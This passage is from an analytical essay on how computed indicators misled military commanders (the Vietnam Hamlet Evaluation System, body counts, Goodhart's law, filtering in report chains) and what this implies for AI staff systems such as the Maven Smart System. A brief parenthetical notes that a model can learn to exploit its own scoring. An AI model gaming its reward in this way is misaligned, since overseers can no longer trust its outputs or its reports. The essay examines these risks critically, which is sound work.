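# What computed-indicator failures in military command imply for AI staff systems

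## Military staffs, computed indicators and the AI systems now in use

A computed indicator is a rating, count or display that a machine derives from reports or sensors to represent a condition nobody observes directly. Such conditions include a village's security, a brigade's readiness for combat and an approaching aircraft's intent. Commanders have used computed indicators since at least the 1960s, and the indicators have sometimes misled them. During the Vietnam War, American advisers filled in monthly worksheets on thousands of hamlets, and a computer converted the worksheets into letter grades. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, working from radar tracks on computer displays, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down.

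Armed forces have begun to give some of the work around such indicators to AI staff systems, which are learned systems that summarize reports, assess a situation or propose plans. Many contain a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can answer questions, summarize and draft in ordinary language. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, a software platform that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It is an open question whether the mechanisms that made older indicators misleading also operate in a system like Maven, and the answer may well differ for each mechanism.

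### The staff and the path of a report

A commander of several thousand troops cannot read every report or work out every plan, so a staff of officers gathers information, writes assessments and drafts plans. Western armies usually divide the staff into numbered sections. In an American division, the second section handles intelligence, the third operations and the fourth logistics. Each section keeps a running estimate of its own subject, such as what the enemy can do or how long the fuel will last. When the commander has a decision to make, the staff works out several candidate plans, called courses of action, tests them against likely enemy responses and recommends one. The commander chooses, sometimes against the recommendation, and the staff writes the orders.

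Suppose a patrol finds that a bridge will probably not bear heavy vehicles. The patrol leader radios the company, where somebody logs a sentence or two. The battalion's intelligence officer compares the entry with other reports and may discard it as a repeat of something already known. If the officer keeps it, the bridge gets one line in the daily summary sent to the brigade. The division sees the bridge as a red symbol on the operational picture, the shared display of where forces are and what they are doing. Somebody shortened the report at every level, usually for good reason, since a division commander who received every log entry would have too many to use. But the shortening tends to remove both the patrol's reasons for its judgment and the word "probably".

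Ground truth is evidence about actual conditions that somebody obtained independently of a given assessment. It reaches a headquarters irregularly, for example when an engineer drives out to inspect a bridge or the first tank tries to cross it.

A computed indicator enters partway along this path. People or sensors supply the inputs, and a rule converts them into a value. Officers can pass on this value more easily than a sentence, because they can add it up, colour a map with it and compare it with last month's. For instance, a brigade's readiness rating may be based on the share of its vehicles that run. That share is a proxy for the brigade's ability to fight, meaning a measurable quantity used in its place.

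An AI staff system can work at several points on the path at once. One platform may label an object in an image, merge the label with other reports, write the summary and suggest a response. It learned to do these things from examples, so an officer who doubts the output has no written formula to look up. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the broader term "AI decision support system" for software that uses AI tools to take in, generate, share and act on information. An AI staff system is one that does work a staff officer would otherwise do.

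### What the Maven Smart System does

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to label objects in drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. "Maven" still refers to the whole programme, including the models that recognize targets. The Maven Smart System is the platform on which officers see and use the results. The fullest public account of the platform is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on official demonstrations, press reports, Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* and unpublished Palantir documentation. Some of these sources are stronger evidence than others, so it matters which ones support the description of each function.

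Maven's data feeds are well documented. Manson reports that the version at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 separate sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown a good deal. The feeds include satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Maven puts on one map the material that analysts used to gather from disconnected terminals, sometimes as printouts.

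Computer-vision models produce machine-labelled detections by searching imagery and drawing a box around anything that resembles a military object. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes Palantir's public demonstrations, in which a yellow outline marks a potential target and a blue one marks friendly forces or a no-strike zone. Analysts can then confirm or reject the label. A yellow box is a computed indicator because it stands for a judgment ("this is probably a missile launcher") that nobody at the scene has made.

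The accuracy of the boxes is much less clear. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites a correct-identification rate of roughly 60 percent from Defense Department data. That single rate doesn't show how accuracy varies with terrain, weather and type of object. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told the same outlet that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets his systems face, because the enemy camouflages them.

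Once an analyst has accepted a detection, the platform can match it with a weapon. The Pentagon's demonstrations show a user selecting a target, viewing the aircraft or missiles within reach and comparing them by distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm proposes and ranks the options. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the sensor feeds. American officials credit Maven with much of the pace of their strikes on Iran in 2026, which shows that the platform was heavily used but not how often officers chose the top-ranked option or what they did when they disagreed with it. CSIS writes that the platform speeds up targeting without loss of analytical rigor, but it offers evidence only about speed and the size of the targeting team.

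The language-model layer resembles staff work most closely, and the evidence for it is the most mixed. According to CSIS, Palantir's documentation describes separate tools for analysing uploaded documents, building interactive assistants and building LLM-powered functions without writing code. It also describes an LLM-powered library of the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. This documentation shows that the tools exist as products, but it cannot show how much officers rely on them.

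Some evidence of actual use comes from people who spoke to the BBC. *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a summary of that reporting by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, says that analysts reviewed satellite and drone imagery in Maven and that the data then went to Anthropic's Claude and other LLMs. These models helped identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors, which are a very ordinary kind of staff writing. The sources, most of them anonymous, did not say how many such reports were prepared or who checked them.

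The public evidence that AI systems draft whole courses of action is weaker. A former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that LLMs can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. Palantir published a demonstration in 2023 in which an analyst uses ordinary language to ask an assistant about battlefield conditions, get several proposed plans and act on one, but the scenario was invented and showed capabilities the company intended to build. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that users now go from a target to a course of action in one system. In context, he seems to have meant pairing a target with a weapon, which is a much smaller task than drafting a plan for a division.

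Military Times reports that Claude, inside Maven, ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The CSIS account mentions neither function. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, denies that AI picks the targets, but his denial would be compatible with AI ranking targets for a human to approve. The matter is publicly unresolved, and it would be a mistake to rely heavily on either version.

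### From targets to supplies

Maven is also expanding beyond intelligence and targeting. Stanley said in September 2026 that the Pentagon was adding force readiness, supply chains and budgets to the platform, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. The Iran war had exposed the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. Later that month, Stanley said the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not good at integrating its logistics back through procurement to the early supply chain (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

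CSET has examined two proposed uses of such software in detail: resupplying artillery units with ammunition, and the 72-hour cycle in which a joint headquarters plans each day's air sorties. The main obstacle in both cases was access to data, because individual units keep much of what the software would need in PowerPoint slides and home-made spreadsheets.

Figures for serviceable trucks or artillery rounds on hand usually start with people reporting on their own units, as many of the older ratings did, while detections in satellite images start with sensor data. The further Maven extends into readiness and supply, the more it will depend on self-reported figures.

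### Who runs it, and which models it uses

In a letter of 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, an established acquisition programme with its own long-term funding, by the end of September. He also moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to Stanley's office and gave future contracting with Palantir to the Army, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carries the Reuters report on the letter. All American combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or a domain such as space, use the platform. James Mazol, a senior research official at the Pentagon, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, as Harper reports. Those counts may include anyone from a targeting officer in a war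 to a National Guard soldier with a new account.

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to deploy its models on classified networks, and Claude powered Maven's language functions until the company and the Pentagon fell into a dispute over its use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline for phasing out the company's products. Claude was still in use when the deadline passed. A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company on 25 September, and the department then declared that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. A BBC report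 reprinted by the Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, quotes people who said that the department was still using Claude only a week before that declaration, including in operations against Iran.

In a television interview on 11 October, Sankar said the replacements were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, together with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar, whose company supplies the platform, also claimed that the change had no operational impact and that users who build applications choose their own models (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Reuters had reported in March that many of Maven's prompts and workflows depended on Claude and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software (published by CNA as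 *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*). Both accounts can be true if "no operational impact" means that the platform kept running. Even then, the new models may not summarize the same reports in the same way or with the same omissions, and users who pick different models may get different summaries of the same input.

### Systems in other countries

NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, and Poland intends to acquire it too, under a programme codenamed Saturn. Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir* reports that Ukrainian forces use Maven and other Palantir products to combine data from thousands of sensors and assign defences against Russian drones. This use is closer to air-defence control than to writing assessments. It also has an advantage over most staff work, because the crew knows within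 minutes whether the drone got through.

The Israeli military has acknowledged a system called Habsora ("the Gospel") that proposes targets to intelligence officers. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported on another system, Lavender. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender gave residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack. If the officers' description is right, Lavender's score was a very old type of computed indicator, since it used a number in place of a fact that nobody had observed.

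Public evidence on China is mostly research papers and procurement notices. In 2024, researchers at a college of China's National Defence University described a virtual commander for computer war games. This was a laboratory experiment, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese headquarters use.

### Three questions for each comparison

On 28 February 2026 an American cruise missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. American forces were using Maven at the time, with Claude built into it. The strike may be a case of officers trusting a machine that was wrong, but press accounts of the investigation also describe an older fault. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site, once part of a naval compound, had changed, but recorded this in a tool with no link to the official target database, which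 dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays the findings of the *Los Angeles Times*, adds that officials reviewed the building several times and nobody updated the entry.

A staff without AI could have made the same mistake from the same database. American planners made a very similar one in 1999, when they relied on outdated maps and records and bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that Bloomberg's later reconstruction of the Minab inquiry cites compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems as well as the outdated record. According to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, Sankar disputes that account, thinks human error is likely,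 and defers to a final report that the Pentagon has yet to release. The disagreement matters in practice because connecting two databases would address a lost note, but excessive trust in a screen would require changes to officers' training and to the time they have to check.

So a resemblance between an old failure and a new one proves very little. Similar outcomes can have different causes, and a cause that operated in 1968 may be missing from a modern headquarters or may have moved to another part of it. Three questions help to separate the cases:

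1. What condition produced the old failure?
2. Is that condition present in an AI staff system?
3. Has anybody measured the effect there?

Suppose the Vietnam hamlet grades drifted upward because advisers supplied them and superiors read them as a verdict on the advisers' own work. The condition for this failure is then that the person who provides the grade has a stake in it. A map that shows AI-generated ratings in the same colours looks similar but does not necessarily share that condition. An LLM has no promotion to gain, but the officers whose reports it uses do, and its training may create a comparable pressure. Each of these possibilities needs its own evidence.

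The third question is the hardest to answer because armed forces seldom publish tests of systems in service. A review by CSET warns that LLMs can present wrong information with confidence, invent justifications and make users readier to accept bad recommendations. These warnings are good reasons to suspect that a condition is present, but they are not measurements of Maven. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia and reports that harm rose when the technology arrived. The rise could have come from the software, more strikes or looser rules on when to strike, and the total alone is not enough to determine which.

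The remaining evidence comes from experiments, most of them on civilians or on models working alone. They can show that an effect exists and roughly how large it is under known conditions, but applying the results to a headquarters at war is always partly guesswork. Results also go out of date when the model changes. The Pentagon would have learned something about its staff work in 2025 from a careful test of Claude inside Maven that year, but perhaps little about the models that do the work now.

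## How a rating becomes the goal

From 1967 onwards, the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) used a computer to assign letter grades to South Vietnamese hamlets. It was partly a reaction against the body count, the reported number of enemy dead, which American commanders still used as their main measure of progress in 1966. Officials in Washington had begun to think that pursuing a high body count often worked against the effort to win over villagers. In October 1966, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked the CIA for a computerized system to measure security and development in the countryside.

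The main alternative to a rating was the narrative report. Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population* recounts that advisers typed reports that could run to hundreds of pages, and that few commanders read them. Observers also came back from the countryside with very different impressions. McNamara admired a paper reporting system that the Marines had built in 1965 and wanted something similar for every hamlet. A team of three designed and programmed the new system in two weeks to meet his deadline of 1 January 1967.

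### From a worksheet to a letter

Each month an American adviser rated every hamlet in his district on a worksheet of 18 indicators, nine on security and nine on social and economic development. He marked each indicator from E (worst) to A (best). For economic programmes, an E meant that none had started and an A meant that most were well advanced. A hamlet could get an A on one of the security indicators only if it had gone a month without enemy incidents in or near it. The adviser also recorded how confident he was in his marks.

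With 11,355 hamlets in 235 districts, the average adviser had to assess about 48 each month on top of his other work. Most advisers spoke little Vietnamese and depended on local officials and interpreters. Villagers had good reason to tell a uniformed foreigner little, since the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, might punish anyone who helped him. After twelve months the adviser went home and a newcomer took over the worksheets.

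The computer turned each mark into a number from 1 to 5 and added the 18 numbers. According to the *List of Scanned Documentation*, the guide that the US National Archives supplies with the surviving files, a total of 45 to 62 earned a C, 63 to 80 a B and 81 to 90 an A. The guide calls these ranges arbitrary, but they exactly match averaging the 18 marks and rounding to the nearest whole number. A hamlet with 62 points averages 3.44 and gets a C, while one more point on any indicator makes it a B.

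Because the marks were added together, good development marks could also offset poor security marks. A hamlet with the worst mark on all nine security indicators and the best on all nine development indicators would total 54, a C, and NARA describes grades A to C as roughly equivalent to the "secure" category of the previous reporting system. Probably no real hamlet was that extreme, but an adviser could honestly raise a hamlet's grade by getting a clinic opened, even if the hamlet became no safer.

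Hamlets under Viet Cong control got no letter and were counted separately. The letter for each of the other hamlets went onto a map and into analyses that reached the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the defense secretary and the president.

### How the later version computed a grade

Studies of the first version found that the grades did not always match conditions and that advisers were not applying a single standard. From 1969 advisers therefore answered factual questions and left the grading to a central computer. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed the method. Most of the 169 questions belonged to one or more of 19 submodels, on subjects such as enemy military presence, law enforcement and public health. For each submodel the computer worked as follows:

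1. It started by treating the five classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), as equally likely.
2. It took the adviser's answer to a question and looked up how probable that answer would be in an A hamlet, a B hamlet and so on. It then used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each class, and repeated this for every question in the submodel.
3. It gave 5 points to an A, 4 to a B and so on down to 1 for an E, and calculated the expected number of points.
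4. It rounded the result to the nearest whole number.

Suppose that two hamlets come out of the second step with these invented probabilities:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Expected points | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hamlet | 5% | 45% | 40% | 10% | 0% | 3.45 | 3 (C) |
| Second hamlet | 5% | 55% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 3.55 | 4 (B) |

The evidence about the two hamlets is almost the same, and B is the most likely class for both, but the first gets a C. A third hamlet with 4.45 points would get the same B as the second, although the gap between their scores is nine times the gap between the first two.

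These scores are for one submodel. The computer then combined the scores from all 19 submodels, two or three at a time, into the overall grade. When it combined two, it averaged the rounded scores and rounded down. If both hamlets have a 4 on the partner submodel, the first ends up with a 3 and the second with a 4. If both have a 3 there, both end up with a 3. A tiny difference in the answers could therefore disappear along the way or affect the final letter grade, and nobody who read the letter could tell which had happened. The computer never printed or saved the unrounded scores.

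The probabilities in the second step came from people. For one submodel, the designers surveyed military officers, whose estimates varied widely, then dropped the most extreme estimates and averaged the rest. Dell and Querubin (2016) add, in an earlier draft of their paper, that the officers' probabilities often did not sum to one, and that the designer John Penquite concluded about expertise on Vietnam, "There are no experts." The consulting firm then ran out of time, so the rules for combining submodels were put together in a hurry.

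### What a grade did to a hamlet

Planners considered the overall grade when they allocated air strikes, along with enemy movements, the position of friendly troops and the aims of the regional command. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not responses to real-time intelligence. For many of those attacks, a planner had to choose among places he knew fairly little about, and nearly all of them had a letter grade.

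Dell and Querubin used the rounding to estimate the strikes' effects. Planners bombed places where the insurgency was already strong, so simply comparing bombed and unbombed hamlets would be misleading. But whether a hamlet's score fell just above or just below a cutoff was close to chance. They obtained the advisers' answers from old computer tapes, found the probability tables in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair, and recalculated the unrounded scores that the computer had discarded. They could then compare hamlets that were nearly identical except for their final grade.

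Scoring just below a cutoff raised a hamlet's share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas by 5.4 percentage points in the next quarter, against an average of 28 percent. The difference appeared at every cutoff except the one between C and D. In a given month, hamlets that just made a B had about a 25 percent chance of a strike, and those that just missed it had about a 30 percent chance. At the cutoff between D and E, the chance was about 55 percent for hamlets just above it and nearly 75 percent for those just below.

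A check with the 1969 scores makes it much more plausible that the grade caused the difference. The system was on trial that year, and nobody sent the computer's grades to the planners. Those grades had no effect on later bombing. The researchers also found no sign that the grades immediately changed where ground troops, naval forces or development teams went, so they attribute the later differences between hamlets mainly to air strikes.

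They estimated the effect of bombing by dividing the jump in each outcome at the cutoff by the jump in strikes. By this estimate, going from no bombing to the average amount over the rest of the war raised the probability of an active Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village by 27 percentage points, compared with an average probability of 38 percent. These squads consisted of local people, so the rise cannot simply reflect fighters arriving from elsewhere. Average bombing also made attacks on officials, local security forces and civilians more common by 9 points and reduced the chance of the local government collecting taxes by 25 points.

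The worse security then showed up in the next quarter's answers and lowered the hamlet's grade, which made further bombing more likely. A planner who took the new grade as fresh evidence about the hamlet was partly seeing the effect of his own earlier strikes.

The direction of these findings is more certain than their size. The cutoffs explain a modest part of the variation in bombing, and estimates of this type become unreliable when that part is small. The estimates also apply only to hamlets where the grade changed the decision to bomb. Planners with detailed intelligence about a valuable target would have struck it whatever its grade. The same advisers who supplied the inputs also reported many of the outcomes, and they might have skewed their answers to make bombing look effective. But separate military records and opinion surveys run by Vietnamese interviewers show effects in the same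 direction.

The study also suggests that nobody manipulated the later grades. If advisers had been nudging hamlets over the cutoffs, there should be a surplus of hamlets just above them, and there is none. The probability tables were classified, so an adviser could not easily have known which answer would lift a hamlet from C to B. The harm that Dell and Querubin measured could occur without cheating, because planners treated nearly identical hamlets differently when their letter grades differed.

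### Body counts and other ways to move a number

The body count was easier to corrupt. American strategy aimed for a "crossover point" at which the enemy would lose fighters faster than he could recruit them, so the number of dead looked like a direct measure of progress and became an important measure of success in parts of the armed forces. The Army also tracked ammunition used and the ratio of enemy to American deaths, and the Air Force counted sorties flown and tons of bombs dropped.

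A unit that wants a higher body count can report deaths that did not happen, and historians generally agree that the figures were exaggerated. It can also count dead civilians as enemy fighters. At worst, it can kill more people who might pass for fighters, a problem that even a perfectly accurate count of bodies would not remove. In 1970 the Army's general counsel examined whether the count encouraged soldiers to break the rules of engagement in this way and found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation, according to the historian Nick Turse, cited by Dell and Querubin. This finding concerned incentives and did not include an estimate of how many people died because of them.

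Hamlet grades could also rise without a false entry. At a press conference in December 1967, a journalist pointed out that the population classed as secure had grown by 500,000 that year, and that about as many villagers had gone into refugee camps. Robert Komer, who ran the American pacification programme, did not deny that advisers might be counting refugees as secured, and replied that people who moved into secured areas did improve the security figures. Belcher also quotes George Allen, one of the system's designers, who thought that some 2,000 hamlets had disappeared because American operations, mainly bombing, destroyed them or drove people out. Saigon's records could therefore show a gain in security when a family fled a destroyed hamlet for a government camp.

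Advisers also had a reason to mark generously, because their superiors wanted to see improvement. David Donovan, who watched the data collection during his tour, wrote in a memoir that overworked advisers handed the task to subordinates, did it hastily and inflated their answers over time to feign progress. One memoir cannot show how common this was. Grades tended to get worse in the years Dell and Querubin studied, which is hard to reconcile with steady inflation everywhere. Generous marking could still have hidden part of a steeper decline.

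### Goodhart's law

The general problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In an army, this typically happens through metric fixation, where people treat the proxy as the goal and put their effort into improving the number.

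In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants of Goodhart's law, only one of which requires anyone to cheat.

The regressional variant comes from noise. Suppose a hamlet's score is its true security plus an error, both are normally distributed, and the errors vary as much as the true values. A hamlet that scores two points above average can then be expected to be only one point more secure than average. Even if every adviser is honest, a commander who picks the ten highest-scoring districts will tend to pick those with generous advisers as well as those that are safe.

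In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds over the usual range fails outside it. Moderate enemy losses may well indicate a weakening enemy, but a division that reports enormous enemy losses month after month may be shelling villages and counting dead civilians as enemy losses.

The causal variant occurs when someone changes the proxy and the goal doesn't change with it. Schools tend to stay open where it is safe, so an open school is decent evidence of safety. But building a school in a dangerous hamlet adds points to the total without removing the danger.

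In the adversarial variant, which is gaming proper, someone manipulates the number for his own ends. The obvious case is an adviser who wants a good report from his superior. The enemy can also do it, for example by staying quiet in a hamlet he effectively controls.

### The case for the hamlet ratings

HES had serious defenders at the time. Brigham, an official who worked on it, argued in 1970 that nobody could generalize about rural Vietnam without an instrument of this kind. A 1972 assessment for the Pentagon's research agency found that the system was well designed despite the rush. Congressman John Tunney had called it "Garbage in, garbage out" in December 1968, after it failed to predict the Tet Offensive, the communist attacks of that January. But HES was describing the condition of each hamlet in the past month, and failing to predict a nationwide surprise attack is not very strong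 evidence that it did this badly.

Many of the people around the system also knew its limits. The worksheet had places for advisers to record their confidence and add comments. The Pentagon paid for a study in which American and Vietnamese researchers went into the field to compare the advisers' ratings with their own judgments and those of hamlet chiefs and residents. Hardly anybody had tested the old narrative reports this way, and narratives can contain as much wishful thinking as letter grades. The grades at least made it possible to notice that two advisers meant different things by a B.

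The data were also better than the system's reputation suggests. Dell and Querubin consider them reasonable, if noisy, and find that large changes in the score correspond closely to changes in security. They cite the historian Gregory Daddis, who blames the failure less on the people who collected the data than on leaders who relied on summary statistics without working out what these implied about their policy. Planners had used the files to help choose where to bomb, and Dell and Querubin later used them to show that the bombing had backfired. The Pentagon had this information during the war, but nobody there seems to have used the rounding to measure the bombing's effects.

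Belcher raises a different objection, which better data would not answer. He argues that disputes over accuracy miss the point, because commanders acted as if the system represented reality. The bombing study supports this only in part. A grade changed where bombs fell, but only by about five percentage points, and planners also used other information. The score seems to have done the most damage where planners had little other information.

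The old failure occurred only when superiors rewarded a number, the people they rewarded could change it, and the actual situation was slow or dangerous to check. The effect of rounding required only that planners acted on the letter rating without seeing how close it had come to being a different one.

### What AI staff systems are bought, trained and judged on

An AI staff system comes surrounded by proxies, and the people who buy, build and use it have a stake in them.

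Buyers look at measures that are easy to present in a budget hearing. For Maven, these include the number of data sources it connects and the number of users. A user count is a fair measure of how far the software has spread, but a poor proxy for better staff work, because an officer who opens the platform on his commander's orders counts as much as one who used it to find an error. An official whose programme needs funding can also easily raise the count by issuing more accounts.

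Training uses another set of proxies. Developers usually train an image model to match labels that people have given to pictures. They often adjust an LLM by rewarding answers that human raters or automated graders prefer. A rater's approval then takes the place of a good summary. If the rater has two minutes and has not seen the patrol reports behind a summary, he may well prefer a smooth paragraph to an awkward one that keeps the word "probably". Little is public about how developers trained the models in Maven for staff work, so this is a reason for suspicion and not a finding. (A model can also learn to exploit its own scoring, which is a separate problem because no officer needs to want it.)

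Speed gets the most attention of the measures in use. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours, according to a widely published figure. Another claim is that about 20 people using Maven can match the output of a targeting cell of some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Speed is valuable because a mobile missile launcher may drive off within the hour, and a slow staff will miss it. It is also much easier to measure honestly than the security of a hamlet, because anyone with a clock and a log can check it.

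A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, though that isn't the time spent on each, because planners probably prepared many of the targets before the war and several teams worked at once. The problem is that the figure doesn't show how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took, how many they rejected, or how many of the objects were what the database said they were. A count of targets struck would include the school in Minab, hit on the first day of the war, in the same way as a launcher.

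The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 has a similar gap. Matching the larger cell's output could mean handling as many targets, or handling as many with the same error rate. Only the second would show that the other 1,980 people had become unnecessary. Some of them presumably did work that software does better, such as copying coordinates between terminals. Others may have known that a building had changed hands, and the number of targets processed wouldn't reflect the loss of that knowledge.

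Neither figure measures whether the strikes helped to win the war. The Air Force's counts of sorties and bomb tonnage in Vietnam didn't measure this either, and Dell and Querubin estimate that much of that bombing strengthened the enemy. Modern weapons are far more accurate, so the result may not apply to Iran, but it shows that a force can become very productive by its own measures while making its position worse.

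Pressure for speed weakened checks on air strikes in Vietnam. Dell and Querubin note that before 1968, planners had to answer detailed questions before allocating a sortie. As the air war accelerated, the military shortened the procedure so that planners could allocate sorties in large numbers. The volume of work was enough to cause this change without an algorithm choosing the targets, and it may have played a part at Minab too.

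The effect of rounding has a fairly close counterpart in image detection. A model typically gives each detection a confidence level, and somebody sets the cutoff above which a box appears on the screen. An object just above the cutoff gets a yellow outline and one just below gets nothing, even if their confidence levels are nearly equal. A score from 1 to 100, like the one that Israeli officers attributed to Lavender, keeps more detail than five letter grades, but a decision to strike still needs a cutoff. A headquarters under pressure to produce more targets can do so by lowering it. Software can easily display the underlying confidence, which the computers in Saigon did not do, so officers can avoid this part of the old failure if they look at the number and it is informative.

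The main conditions of the old failure are present for speed and user counts. Officials publicize the numbers, the people who benefit from them can influence them, and checking what a strike hit is slow. It is unknown whether the numbers have already distorted the work inside Maven, because nobody has published a measurement. The useful measurements would be the share of machine-proposed targets that reviewers reject and the share of accepted targets that later prove wrong, at different rates of work. The results could easily favour the software, because if Maven takes over the copying and sorting, reviewers might have more time for each target than they had in 2003. But a headquarters that used the saved time for checking would strike fewer targets a day, or need more than 20 people to strike as many, so it would look worse in the published figures than one that didn't.

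## How bad news is lost in a chain of human reports

A commander can get a false impression of a hamlet even when the adviser graded it honestly, because several people usually handle a report on its way up. Each has less time for it than the person below and answers to a superior for what it contains. Most of what they cut is clutter, but they can also cut warnings.

### Why each level shortens and softens

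The simplest cause is limited attention. A brigade staff that receives eighty pages a day from its battalions may have room for two in its own report, so it has to leave out some of their doubts. The reader at the top can't easily recover what is missing. Econlib's *Bureaucratic Information Gathering* points out that decision-makers in a bureaucracy don't speak to the experts directly, so misunderstandings are hard to clear up.

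The bias towards good news comes from incentives. Shortening a report need not create it, since a tired officer may drop "the bridge is sound" as readily as "the bridge is weak". According to Mises Wire's summary of *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), the economist Gordon Tullock argued that officials may have no incentive to pass on the truth if their careers depend on pleasing a superior. He was objecting to the usual picture of a hierarchy, in which each official picks out the important facts and passes them up until the president receives a two-page memo. Econlib adds that government lacks profit as a measure of performance, so superiors promote people based on things like flattery, seniority and popularity.

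Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, assumed only that officials act in their own interest at least part of the time. Some are "climbers", who want more power, income and prestige and so have a reason to report progress. Others are "conservers", who want to keep what they have and so have a reason to leave out faults they might be blamed for. Downs argued that under many common conditions these distortions accumulate from level to level instead of canceling out, so the people at the top get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. The paper only lists hypotheses from a much longer book and doesn't provide evidence for them.

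Reporting rules can also lead officers who are neither ambitious nor afraid to leave out bad news. A weekly form with a space for the number of villages a unit has taken lets an officer report progress, but it may have no space for doubts about last week's entry.

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described a loss that occurs even when everyone is honest. In what they called uncertainty absorption, somebody draws an inference from evidence and passes on the inference without the evidence. An example is the bridge that a patrol doubted and the division saw only as a red symbol. The bridge may well be unsafe, but the division commander can't tell whether an engineer measured cracks in its supports or a patrol glimpsed them at dusk, so he can only decide how far to trust the people who sent the report. The hamlet grades were an extreme case, since the computer discarded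 even the unrounded scores.

### The arithmetic of five levels

Suppose a warning has to pass through five levels to reach the commander, and each level passes it on with probability 0.8. The probability that it arrives is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the commander would miss most warnings even though each officer passes on most of those they receive.

This also makes silence much less informative. A commander might think there is an even chance of serious trouble on his flank, and know that any trouble would lead somebody to send a warning. With a perfect chain, hearing nothing would mean that the flank was safe. With this one, the probability of trouble given silence is (0.5 × 0.67) / (0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5), or about 40 percent.

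Suppose each of the five levels raises a hamlet's grade by one step with probability 0.2. The expected inflation is 5 × 0.2, or one grade. About 33 percent of grades arrive unchanged, 41 percent rise by one step and 26 percent rise by two or more. A commander who subtracted one grade from every report would get the average right, but he would be right about an individual hamlet only 41 percent of the time. He would be right 33 percent of the time if he took every grade at face value, so knowing the average inflation improves his accuracy by only 8 percentage points.

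The calculations assume that all levels are equally frank, that they act independently, that the commander has no other source and that a grade always has room to rise. The last assumption is false on a five-letter scale, because an A can't rise and a B can rise only once. B hamlets therefore gain 0.67 of a grade on average, while E hamlets gain almost exactly one, so inflation narrows the reported gap between the worst hamlets and the best.

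Independence is also doubtful, because officers in the same army tend to fear the same things. Suppose every officer passes on all warnings about the same 80 percent of subjects and none about the rest. Then 80 percent of warnings arrive, more than if the losses were independent, but the missing ones always concern the same subjects, probably those on which the commander has made his wishes clear. Repeating those warnings doesn't help, whereas with independent losses a warning sent every week would have an 86 percent chance of getting through at least once in five weeks.

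The simple model also leaves out the benefit of filtering. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 warnings are real, and that each level passes on a real one with probability 0.8 and a false alarm with probability 0.3:

| Levels | Real warnings that arrive | False alarms that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 297 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 89 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 27 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 2.4 |

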